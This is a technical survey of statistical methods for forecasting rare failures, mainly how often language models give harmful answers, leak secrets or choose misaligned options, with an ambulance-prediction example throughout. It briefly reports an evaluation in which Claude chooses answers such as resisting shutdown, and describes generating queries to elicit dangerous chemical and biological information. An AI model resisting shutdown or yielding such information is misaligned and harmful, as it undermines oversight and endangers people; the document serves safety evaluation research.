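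This assumption is more plausible for the score than for q itself. Because q cannot exceed 1, its tail has a known endpoint and cannot be exponential all the way. The score has no upper limit, because the first logarithm turns a q of 1 into zero and the second turns that zero into infinity. A q of 0.01 has a score of −1.5, a q of 0.5 has 0.4, and a q of 0.99 has 4.6. If the share of queries with q within d of 1 shrinks like a power of d as d approaches 0, the scores have an exponential tail, as do the log loss and Zhou's logit scores.

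However, that argument applies only to queries with q near 1. In the example, the ten highest values of q range from about one in a million to one in 10,000, and how q behaves near 1 does not determine the slope of the tail in that range. For some models, q may also have a ceiling below 1. If no query could raise q above 0.3, the scores would end at −0.19 and their limiting shape would be zero or negative, but the line would continue past that point.

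Jones and colleagues justify the line by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which the log of a model's loss falls linearly with the log of the computing power. Trying more queries and keeping the one with the highest q is a little like running an optimiser for longer, so the highest score might also rise linearly with log N. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it is not evidence that the tail is straight. The limit theorem also allows a bounded or heavy tail, and Jones and colleagues leave testing for those to later work.

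With ten scores, a test could hardly distinguish these tail shapes, because the standard error of the estimated shape ξ̂ would be about 0.3. If the average excess over the tenth-highest score stays the same, a shape of −0.2 lowers the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query from 1.7% to 0.2%, and a shape of 0.2 raises it to 18%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues took 19 pieces of information about making dangerous chemical or biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries intended to extract each one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. In most experiments, q was the probability of one specific answer or of a keyword in it, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without sampling.

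They then divided the queries into as many separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as possible, forecast the highest q in each deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual value. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecast in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

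| Evaluation queries | Line, 10,000 deployment queries | Log-normal, 10,000 | Line, 90,000 deployment queries | Log-normal, 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 1.16 | 2.72 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 2.10 | 1.43 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

For 10,000 deployment queries, the line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 140 with 100 evaluation queries and about 19 with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved with more data, but it was slightly more accurate than the line with only 100 queries.

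The errors for 90,000 deployment queries are less reliable than those for 10,000. The 100,000 queries for each piece of information provide only one deployment set of 90,000, compared with nine of 10,000, so chance has a much larger effect on the last two columns. With 100 evaluation queries, the line's error was smaller when forecasting for 90,000 queries than for 10,000, although extrapolating further should increase the error.

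Overall, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the mean error was 1.67 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, a factor of more than 2,000. Misses this large are possible because many of the probabilities are tiny. A given error in the score multiplies log q by a fixed factor, so it changes q by many more powers of ten when q is 10⁻³⁰ than when q is 10⁻². The tiny probabilities also keep the average absolute error below 0.02, so that figure is little evidence that the forecasts are good.

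The line underestimated the true value in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates matter more for safety because they make a model look less dangerous than it is. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores depends mostly on ordinary queries, and its tail falls faster than an exponential one. When the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the log-normal method's mean error in forecasting behaviour frequency rose from 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten, while the line's fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

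Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting shutdown, under 100,000 different instructions about its role. Errors in the highest q were much smaller here, at 0.06 orders of magnitude for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal method, because many of the probabilities were already large.

Another experiment measured q more realistically, by sampling 100 or more answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether each contained a keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 powers of ten on average, compared with 0.47 when the highest q in the evaluation set was used as the forecast. The deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the experiment covered only cases where the highest q in a first sample of 100 queries was below 0.5.

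Estimating q from sampled answers adds an error that calculating it from output probabilities does not. Suppose that all 1,000 queries have a true q of 1%, so there is no tail. With 100 sampled answers per query, about a third of the queries would produce no bad answer, and the ten highest estimates would be around 4% to 5%. A line fitted to those ten scores would extrapolate a tail that is only sampling noise. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates failure rates for individual prompts in a similar way, with a binomial model, and warns that its uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if repeated answers are correlated.

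### How much a line through ten points varies

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts and list them as future work. If the tail is exponential, an interval for each forecast is easy to derive.

For an exponential tail with scale σ, the gap between the i-th highest score and the next one down is exponentially distributed with mean σ/i and independent of the other gaps. Multiplying each of the nine gaps between the ten highest scores by its i gives nine independent values with mean σ. Their average estimates σ with a relative standard error of 1/√9, or a third. Twice the sum of these values, divided by σ, follows a chi-squared distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval for σ runs from 0.57 to 2.19 times the estimate, however many queries the ten scores came from.

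In the example, the estimated scale of 0.176 could therefore be from 0.10 to 0.39. Extending the tail from the tenth-highest score gives a forecast of 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query, with an interval from 0.1% to 38%. The interval leaves out the smaller uncertainty in the position of the tenth-highest score and assumes that the shape is exactly zero. The target is at an extrapolation distance of d = 1,000, and there are only ten exceedances.

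Least squares uses the ten scores less efficiently than averaging the nine gaps does. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the exact distribution of the fitted line's error on an exponential tail. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, the mean squared error is 10.4σ². Subtracting the squared bias (1.0σ²) and the unavoidable variation in the highest deployment score (1.6σ²) leaves a variance of about 7.8σ² for the forecast itself. This implies a relative standard error of about 43% for the slope of score against log N, compared with 33% for the average of the nine gaps.

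The line is also biased upwards. On a logarithmic scale, the highest of n scores lies, on average, further out in the tail than the position 1/(n+1) implies, so the fitted scores rise too quickly as queries get rarer. Fitting the log probability to the score and then solving for the score makes the rise even steeper. In large samples, the line overshoots the highest deployment score by an average of (0.318·log(N/n) + 0.061)σ.

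Combining this formula with the 43% gives the following for an exactly exponential tail. Both error columns are in units of σ.

| Deployment size ÷ evaluation size | Average overshoot | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Suppose the example's tail were exactly straight and its true one-in-100,000 level were 1.7%. If many teams each used a separate evaluation set of 1,000 queries, their forecasts would centre on about 6%. Forecasts one standard error below and above that centre would be 0.4% and 23%.

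The overshoot also explains two of the results from Jones and colleagues. Their forecasts tended to overestimate slightly, and longer forecasts overestimated by more, as the formula predicts. Only 34% of their forecasts were underestimates, which they took as a sign of bias because an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. A rough calculation from the same figures gives about 40% for a perfectly straight tail. The slight overestimation is therefore mostly a by-product of how they plotted and fitted the points, and a different fitting rule could remove it.

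In a test on behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each setting. Averaging the forecasts over these sets reduced the line's mean error from 0.80 to 0.38 powers of ten, but reduced the log-normal method's only from 3.7 to 3.5. About half of the line's error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set, and developers with a single set cannot remove that error by averaging.

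A better formula can reduce the forecast error only so far. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, in their setting of 44 and 891 queries, any forecast that uses only the ten highest scores and adjusts to their position and scale has a mean squared error of at least 5.1σ², about half the line's. Using more scores would reduce the noise further, but it would lower the threshold and so risk bias.

### Noise, curvature and missing inputs

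Real tails are rarely exactly exponential. Schwarzer and Niekum write the error in forecasting the highest deployment score as

forecast error = noise + curvature − missing inputs,

plus a remainder that is small for tails that bend gently. A positive error means that the forecast was too high.

The noise is the error that remains when the tail is perfectly straight. Its distribution differs between models only in the scale σ, and at the sizes used by Jones and colleagues it raises the forecast on average.

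Curvature makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because the scores then rise more slowly than the line, and too low if the tail is heavier. For example, if the scores are normally distributed, one query in 100 scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 scores more than 3.09 above it. A line through these two levels puts the one-in-100,000 level at 4.62, but the true level is 4.26.

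Missing inputs always push the forecast down. They matter when a rare, risky kind of query appears in deployment but not in the evaluation set, as the farm calls might for the ambulance service. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, an evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line is then fitted only to ordinary queries. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that when scores on ordinary queries carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary queries can work. Fitting a GPD instead of a straight line would allow for curvature, but it would not correct for the missing queries.

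They tested the straight line on user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The score came from the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They used 44 messages as the evaluation set, varied the size of the deployment set, and repeated each setting 200 times for eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

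For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the median forecast, with no consistent trend as models got larger. These factors are larger than a typical error because they come from the worst deployment size for each model.

These results differ from the mild overestimates that Jones and colleagues found. One plausible reason is that they generated all their queries about each piece of information from a single set of instructions, while real messages are much more varied and more likely to include rare, risky kinds. A heavy tail would also produce underestimates, and the two explanations cannot be told apart from the size of the error alone.

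### Fine-tuning the model to suit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models, rather than the forecasting method, so that the straight line would describe them better. During fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), they repeatedly split a set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

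A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. The score was based on the probability that its reply would begin with the password. In an early version, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk score.

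With this safeguard, the squared error for passwords held out of training fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when the model was trained directly not to leak. The highest leak probability fell by about 40 powers of ten with either method. In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward.

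Much of the improvement came from reducing the spread of the scores, because every term in the forecast error shrinks with σ. In a harder version of the password game, fine-tuning reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. But when Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to about their original spread, the error was five times larger than before training, because fine-tuning had made the tail narrower but not straighter.

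A gentler method penalised both narrowing the tail and raising any score above its original value. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat messages, and most of this reduction remained after rescaling. It also changed the models' ordinary behaviour much less.

In the first attempts on WildChat, the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied to the wrong part of the reply, and the fine-tuned models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. The forecasts became far more accurate, but Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence.

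They also checked whether fine-tuning had only moved the leaks to later in the reply, where the score would not detect them. A larger model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies before fine-tuning and in none afterwards. Each prompt supplied four of those replies, so n in the 3/n rule should be the number of prompts, 2,016. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 670 prompts of this kind would produce a leak within four replies. The bound is looser if prompts for the same password tend to fail together.

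### Observing the rare event instead

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid extrapolation by steering their tests towards severe behaviour until they observe it. This is one of several ways to raise the failure rate during testing. Their method, RareTrap, needs only a model's answers, not its internal probabilities.

RareTrap defines which prompts can occur and how likely each one is. To generate a prompt, it draws a short list of normally distributed random numbers, uses a second language model's internal representations of words to turn these numbers into a sequence of positions, and picks the nearest word or word fragment for each position. The model under test always gives its most probable answer, so all the randomness comes from the prompts. RareTrap then scores the severity of the answer, either by its length or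 by how much it repeats itself.

The rare-event calculation proceeds in rounds. The first round tests randomly drawn prompts and keeps a fixed share, say a tenth, with the most severe answers. The least severe answer kept sets the cutoff. The next round makes small random changes to the numbers used to generate those prompts and keeps only results at least as severe as the cutoff. The cutoff is then raised so that a tenth pass again, and the rounds continue until some answers reach the target severity. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round and the share of final answers that reach the target. If three rounds each keep a tenth and 30 of the last 100 answers reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

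Eshra and colleagues applied this to ten open-weight models with both severity measures, and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with answer length only. They report finding severe behaviour and estimating its probability with as few as 200 evaluations.

The estimate is still imprecise when there are few evaluations. Suppose 200 evaluations are split into two rounds of 100 and a tenth pass in each round, giving an estimate of 1 in 100. The relative standard error is then at least 42%, compared with 70% for counting failures among 200 random prompts. The real error is larger than 42% because each new prompt is a slight variation on an earlier one, so the 100 results in the second round are not independent.

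More evaluations cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. The set of possible prompts depends on the second language model, and Eshra and colleagues found that the estimated probabilities varied substantially with the choice of that model. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use. Prompts chosen this way may not resemble what users type. RareTrap therefore relies on an assumption about the prompts, whereas the line used by Jones and colleagues relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

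### Deployments more than a thousand times larger

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, because they needed to check their forecasts against the true answer. They could have run evaluations of that size directly. Forecasts for billions of queries are more useful, and the researchers expect these to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

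Even when the tail is perfectly straight, forecasting to a million times the evaluation size instead of a thousand times raises the standard error from 5.0σ to 8.9σ and doubles the average overshoot. In the example, the true level for one query in a billion would be about 44%. Ignoring the overshoot, forecasts one standard error below and above that level would be 2% and 85%.

A successful test also supports the line only over the range tested. Using 1,000 queries to forecast 100,000 checks the tail from about one query in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and the slope could change beyond that. On real data, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the direction of the error changed with the size of the evaluation set. They scored about 121,000 WildChat messages, flagged or marked as toxic, by the probability that a model's reply would begin with a harmful word. With deployments ten times larger than the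 evaluation set, the average error was −2.5 local scale units with 1,000 evaluation queries, +0.4 with 5,000 and +3.4 with 25,000. A developer who checked the method at only one size could therefore have misjudged both the direction and the size of the error at another.

A test of this size can miss rare kinds of query entirely. If one query in ten million is of an especially risky kind, a pool of 100,000 queries has only a 1% chance of containing any, while a billion deployment queries would contain about 100.

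The 72% success rate is also not a reliable estimate of the coverage of a factor-of-ten interval for new models and behaviours. Forecasts for the same piece of information use queries from the same set of 100,000, and the models that answered them are closely related, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. Real users may change what they ask, and people trying to misuse a model adapt to its refusals. When Schwarzer and Niekum put only the mildest kind of prompt in the evaluation set and the other kinds in deployment, the squared forecast error in the password game rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures yet have extremes arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. In their example, the sources differ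 in only about two queries out of every N.

Jones and colleagues also suggest forecasting from live traffic by tracking the highest elicitation probability as queries arrive. Each forecast would need to extrapolate only slightly beyond the queries already seen, and the data would include new kinds of query as users began to send them.

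## Getting tighter or safer statements from the same budget

Live traffic provides new data only after release. Before then, developers with a fixed budget can respond to a wide or unreliable interval in two ways. They can assume less about the tail, which makes their statement safer but usually weaker. They can also spend the budget on examples that are more likely to fail, which makes the statement tighter but requires more control over the model or its inputs.

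### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the developers take n examples that the model did not train on and calculate a score for each that measures how wrong the model was. For the ambulance model, the score can be the absolute error on each of the 1,000 validation calls. To get an interval that contains the true arrival time with probability 1 − α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

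(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The interval for a new call is the predicted time plus or minus that score.

A 95% interval uses the error at position 951, which is the 50th largest and just over 20 minutes. A 99.9% interval uses position 1,000, the largest error, which is 38 minutes. A 99.99% interval would need position 1,001, which does not exist, so by convention the score is infinite. The interval then contains every possible arrival time, which makes it correct but useless. The score is infinite whenever α is below 1/(n + 1), the chance that a new error exceeds all n earlier ones. The developers would need at least 9,999 calls for a finite 99.99% interval.

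The guarantee holds for any sample size if the validation calls and the new call are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. But Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that it is an average over both calibration sets and inputs. With 1,000 calibration calls, the true coverage of a nominal 95% interval varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Because the guarantee also averages over inputs, an interval that works for 95% of all calls may work for a much smaller share of calls from remote farms.

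### Extending the interval with a GPD

Pasche and colleagues replace the missing score with an extrapolated one. They fit a GPD to the k largest calibration scores and estimate the level that only a share α of scores exceed:

q̂ = u + (σ̂/ξ̂) · ((k/(nα))^ξ̂ − 1).

For the ambulance errors, with a shape of zero and a scale of 5 minutes, the level that one error in 10,000 exceeds is 20 + 5 log(500), or 51 minutes. Because such estimates can be too low in small samples, Pasche and colleagues recommend the upper end of a confidence interval instead. Suppose the interval is for the level that a share α₁ of scores exceed, and it misses that level with probability α₂. They prove that the prediction interval has the required coverage if

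(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α.

Splitting α equally is a natural choice. For 99.99% coverage, the ambulance developers would then need a 99.995% confidence interval for the level that one error in 20,000 exceeds.

That requirement is very demanding for 50 exceedances. If the exceedances exactly match an exponential tail, the upper end of the profile likelihood interval is about 5,800 minutes, or four days. By comparison, an ordinary 95% interval for the level exceeded by one error in 10,000 has an upper end of about two hours. The conformal version is much longer because its rule counts every failure of the confidence interval as a missed call. In fact, an interval that fails will often fail only narrowly, and the next call would almost certainly still fall inside it. The Bayesian average described earlier avoids this overcounting, but its result depends on how the developers weight the possible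 tail shapes.

Pasche and colleagues report that the profile likelihood can be almost flat on its upper side when α and the sample are both small, which makes the upper limit of the interval hard to compute. The bootstrap avoids this problem, but its upper limits are sometimes too low.

The method is more useful when the calibration set is larger or the required coverage is only slightly beyond what the set can support. In simulations, it gave finite intervals with better coverage than existing methods. Pasche and colleagues also applied it to one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, where the danger is a flood higher than the forecast allows for. Several machine learning models predicted a very high level for the next day's flow, and the score was the actual flow minus that level, so the GPD only had to describe how far the flow rose above an already extreme forecast. Ordinary conformal intervals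 were either infinite or contained the flow less often than required, while the extended intervals had better coverage.

The extension loses the guarantee that makes conformal prediction attractive. Coverage now depends on the confidence interval, and therefore the GPD, being right. Engelke and colleagues say the coverage holds only asymptotically and under certain assumptions, so the small-sample problems described earlier still apply.

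### Assuming only the shape of the tail

Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, bound the tail probability without using a GPD. They assume only that the density of the errors decreases beyond some threshold. A stronger version also assumes that the density is convex there, so it falls less and less steeply. Nearly all standard distributions have such a tail. The upper bound is the highest tail probability among all distributions that fit both the assumption and the data.

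The method takes a threshold, a confidence interval for the error density there, a limit on how steeply the density falls there, and confidence limits on summaries of the errors above the threshold, such as their share and average. The bound holds with 95% confidence if these intervals and limits are all correct together 95% of the time, so each must be looser than it would be alone.

When the inputs are known exactly, the convex version has a simple solution. Let β be the share of errors above the threshold, η the density at the threshold and ν its steepness there. Beyond a distance of η/ν above the threshold, the worst-case probability is

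β − η²/(2ν).

If the ambulance errors have an exponential tail above 20 minutes, with β = 0.05, η = 0.01 per minute and ν = 0.002 per minute squared, the worst-case probability of exceeding any level beyond 25 minutes is 0.025. The worst-case density falls in a straight line to almost zero at 25 minutes. Half of the probability above 20 minutes lies under that line, and the other half can lie arbitrarily far away.

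The bound on errors above an hour is therefore 250 per 10,000 calls, compared with 30 from the 3/n rule. If the developers also knew that the average excess was exactly 5 minutes, the bound would fall to about 11 per 10,000. In practice they would have to allow for sampling error in every input, which would raise the bound again.

Bai and colleagues compared the convex version with a GPD fit on simulated samples of 500 values, repeated 200 times. Both methods bounded the probability that a value falls between two levels, which were chosen to make the true probability exactly 0.5%. The table shows the average 95% upper bound as a multiple of the true probability, with its coverage in brackets.

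| Data | Enclosed share | GPD fit | Convex tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 90th to 90.5th percentile | 0.93 (65%) | 1.71 (100%) |
| Gamma | 99th to 99.5th | 1.71 (97%) | 3.05 (100%) |
| Lognormal | 90th to 90.5th | 1.00 (73%) | 1.86 (100%) |
| Lognormal | 99th to 99.5th | 1.73 (98.5%) | 3.98 (100%) |
| Pareto | 90th to 90.5th | 1.06 (83%) | 2.20 (100%) |
| Pareto | 99th to 99.5th | 1.63 (98%) | 6.83 (99.5%) |

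Bai and colleagues conclude that a GPD suits users who want the right order of magnitude, while their method suits cautious users who want a valid bound. But the GPD's failures in this experiment were near the 90th percentile, not in the far tail. At the 99th percentile, its bounds were valid and a quarter to half as high as the convex ones.

The experiment also omits a comparison with counting. An interval with a true probability of 0.5% should contain 2.5 of the 500 values on average, and the exact 95% upper limit based on the count would average about 2.8 times the true probability. The limit would never fall below the true probability, because even a count of zero gives 0.6%. Counting is therefore tighter than the convex bound at the 99th percentile for all three distributions, and looser at the 90th. The shape assumption helps most for moderately large errors, where there are enough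 data to estimate the density.

Even this mild assumption can fail. If toxicity scores cluster near 1, their density rises towards that limit. A rare group of inputs with its own typical error can also produce a second peak.

### Importance sampling

Weaker assumptions make a statement safer, but a tighter one needs data that contain more failures. Importance sampling gets them by drawing examples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the alteration. Each failure counts in proportion to its true probability divided by its probability under the altered distribution. With m samples, the estimate is

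p̂ = (1/m) · Σ P(y)/Q(y),

where the sum runs over the failures y, P is the true distribution and Q the altered one.

Suppose a language model leaks a password plainly in 9 of every 100,000 replies and spelled backwards in 1, so p is 1 in 10,000. An altered copy of the model leaks it plainly in 30% of replies and backwards in 0.1%. A plain leak from the copy has a weight of 0.00009/0.3 = 0.0003, and a backwards leak has a weight of 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01.

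Among 100 replies from the copy, about 30 leak the password plainly. They contribute 30 × 0.0003/100, or 9 in 100,000, which equals the true rate of plain leaks. A hundred replies from the original model would almost certainly contain no leak. The 100 weighted replies are about as informative as 85,000 ordinary ones.

The backwards leaks cause the remaining error. In nine batches out of ten, none appears and the estimate is about 10% too low. In the tenth, there is usually one, which roughly doubles the estimate. If the copy never spelled the password backwards, the estimate would stay too low however many replies the developers sampled. If backwards leaks were also the more common kind in the original model, the estimate could be many times too low, with a narrow interval around it.

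Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They also explain that weights become unstable in long outputs because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens (words or parts of words). A ratio of only 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000, so a few replies can dominate the estimate. One remedy for under-coverage is to sample from a mixture of several altered distributions, so that a failure that doesn't appear under one may still appear under another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as umbrella sampling.

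### Measuring rare harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) used importance sampling to measure how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query, which is the elicitation probability that the straight-line forecast takes as input. They sampled whole answers from altered versions of the model that misbehave more often, had a second model judge the answers, and reweighted the harmful ones.

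They first showed that testing one answer per question can miss most of the questions a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open-weight models. When they took only the most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

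The reweighted estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers, because the ordinary estimates used for comparison are noisy there. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary answers will contain one harmful answer on average, but often none or two.

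Angell and colleagues also excluded queries for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so the comparison includes queries with true rates below 1 in 10,000 only when ordinary sampling overestimated those rates. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical amount of ordinary sampling.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Another model rephrased 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one question, the estimated probability that Llama would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 for the most harmful rephrasing. A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from similar ones.

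To forecast that risk, they divided the 7,725 rephrased questions at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of N new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^N.

If one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds τ, for example, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 new queries will. These forecasts closely matched the results for the unseen queries.

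This is an easier test than forecasting a real deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times larger than the evaluation set, so the forecast hardly had to extrapolate. The split also put rephrasings of the same question in both sets. Each question had 25 versions, and the chance that none of them landed in the evaluation set was about 1 in 7,500. The unseen queries were new wordings of questions already evaluated, and the number of independent questions was closer to 309 than to 7,725.

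The method also needs access to the model's internals, and Yang and colleagues point out that building the altered model takes examples of the failure, which may be hard to find. They train theirs without such examples, using a smooth score that rises as outputs get closer to the failure. In tests on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as 1 in 1 billion, their method's gains were largest for events below 1 in 10 million. For one family of these events, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training.

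The estimates are still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from GPT-2, a small and old model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. Many of the events were simple, such as the presence of particular tokens, and the largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters.

Other methods sample only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, regularly move the sampling budget towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the failure. Another option is to search over prompts instead of answers, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that this search often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest failures, so the estimate is zero.

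### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. Their main example is a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens securely. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. The model typically does not fail in 2,000 attempts, and directly measuring the failure rates of both this model and the original took a few hundred thousand attempts.

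They built a series of altered models, indexed by a number α. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the model before fine-tuning is at α = 0. The failure becomes steadily more common at higher values. The method then has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** Construct the series of models.
2. **Locate.** Choose an α at which failures are common but have not begun to level off. The choice uses only how far each model's outputs have moved from the original's, so nobody has to label them as failures or successes.
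3. **Estimate.** Draw about 1,000 outputs at that α, label them, and calculate both the failure rate and the rate at which its logarithm rises with α.

Both numbers come from a single batch because the developers can calculate how fast the probability of each failing output increases with α. The slope of the log failure rate equals the average of these growth rates over the failures. The estimate for the target model then lies on the straight line through the measured point with that slope.

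In the coding example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α = 4.5, which is 5.5 units from the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.5, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 1.7.

The method assumes that the log failure rate changes linearly with α between the model where the developers measure it and the one they care about. This assumption replaces the one about the tail of the errors and is easier to check, because the developers can test models in between. The check needs more data as failures become rarer, though. The error from a slight curve also grows with distance. If the slope changed by 0.05 per unit of α, the estimate would be off by a factor of about two over 5.5 units.

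For 37 of 41 failure rates, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The comparison included only rates that produced at least five failures in direct testing, so it provides little evidence about rarer failures. Some rates produced only five, which makes the direct measurement itself uncertain by a factor of two to three.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling, which doesn't require a straight-line fit. On short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, reweighting was about as accurate as extrapolation. Reweighting was more accurate with a version of Angell and colleagues' selection method, but that version required about four times as many labels.

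The results were mixed for complete functions, where code can be insecure in several ways. In one case, the altered model never produced the kinds of failure that the target model made. The reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times too high. In another case, the altered model produced nearly all of the target model's kinds of failure. The reweighted estimate was then 1.3 times too high, and the straight-line estimate was five times too high.

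The choice of α matters too. In a separate test, measuring one unit closer to saturation gave estimates for all 35 targets, but only 6 were within a factor of three. The evidence so far is from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which the developer has but outside testers often lack.

### What the ambulance developers can state

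The ambulance developers cannot use the language model methods directly. Their model always gives the same prediction for the same call, so the randomness lies in which calls come in, and they do not know the probability of each call. But they can choose which kinds of call to collect. Suppose that remote farms make up 2% of calls, and that the developers suspect from their largest errors that farms are a separate group. They could use their budget for 1,000 more calls entirely on farms and give each call a weight of 0.02, which is farms' share of all calls (2%) divided by their share of the new sample (100%).

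Under the mixture described earlier, these calls would contain about five errors above an hour, compared with about 0.1 in 1,000 ordinary calls. Finding five would show, with 95% confidence, that farms add between 0.3 and 2.3 such errors per 10,000 calls.

The table sets this beside the statements that the original 1,000 errors support, assuming the 50 exceedances match an exponential tail.

| Route | Statement about new calls | Confidence | Main assumption |
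|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Fewer than 30 per 10,000 miss by over an hour | 95% | New calls resemble the validation calls |
| Split conformal | The next error is at most 38 minutes, with probability 99.9% | Exact on average over validation sets | Exchangeable calls |
| GPD with profile likelihood | Fewer than about 9 per 10,000 miss by over an hour | Nominally 95% | The GPD holds from 20 to 60 minutes |
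| Conformal with a GPD | The next error is at most four days, with probability 99.99% | Nominal | The GPD holds much further out |
| Convex tail | Fewer than 250 per 10,000 miss by over an hour, or 11 with the average excess known | Below 95% until the inputs have margins for error | The density falls ever more slowly |
| 1,000 extra farm calls | Farms add 0.3 to 2.3 errors above an hour per 10,000 calls | 95% | The share of farm calls is known |

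The farm calls give by far the narrowest interval, but only for farms. Ordinary calls could still contribute up to 30 errors of more than an hour per 10,000, because the developers have no new data on them. This is the under-coverage problem again, since a sample aimed at one kind of failure cannot rule out another.

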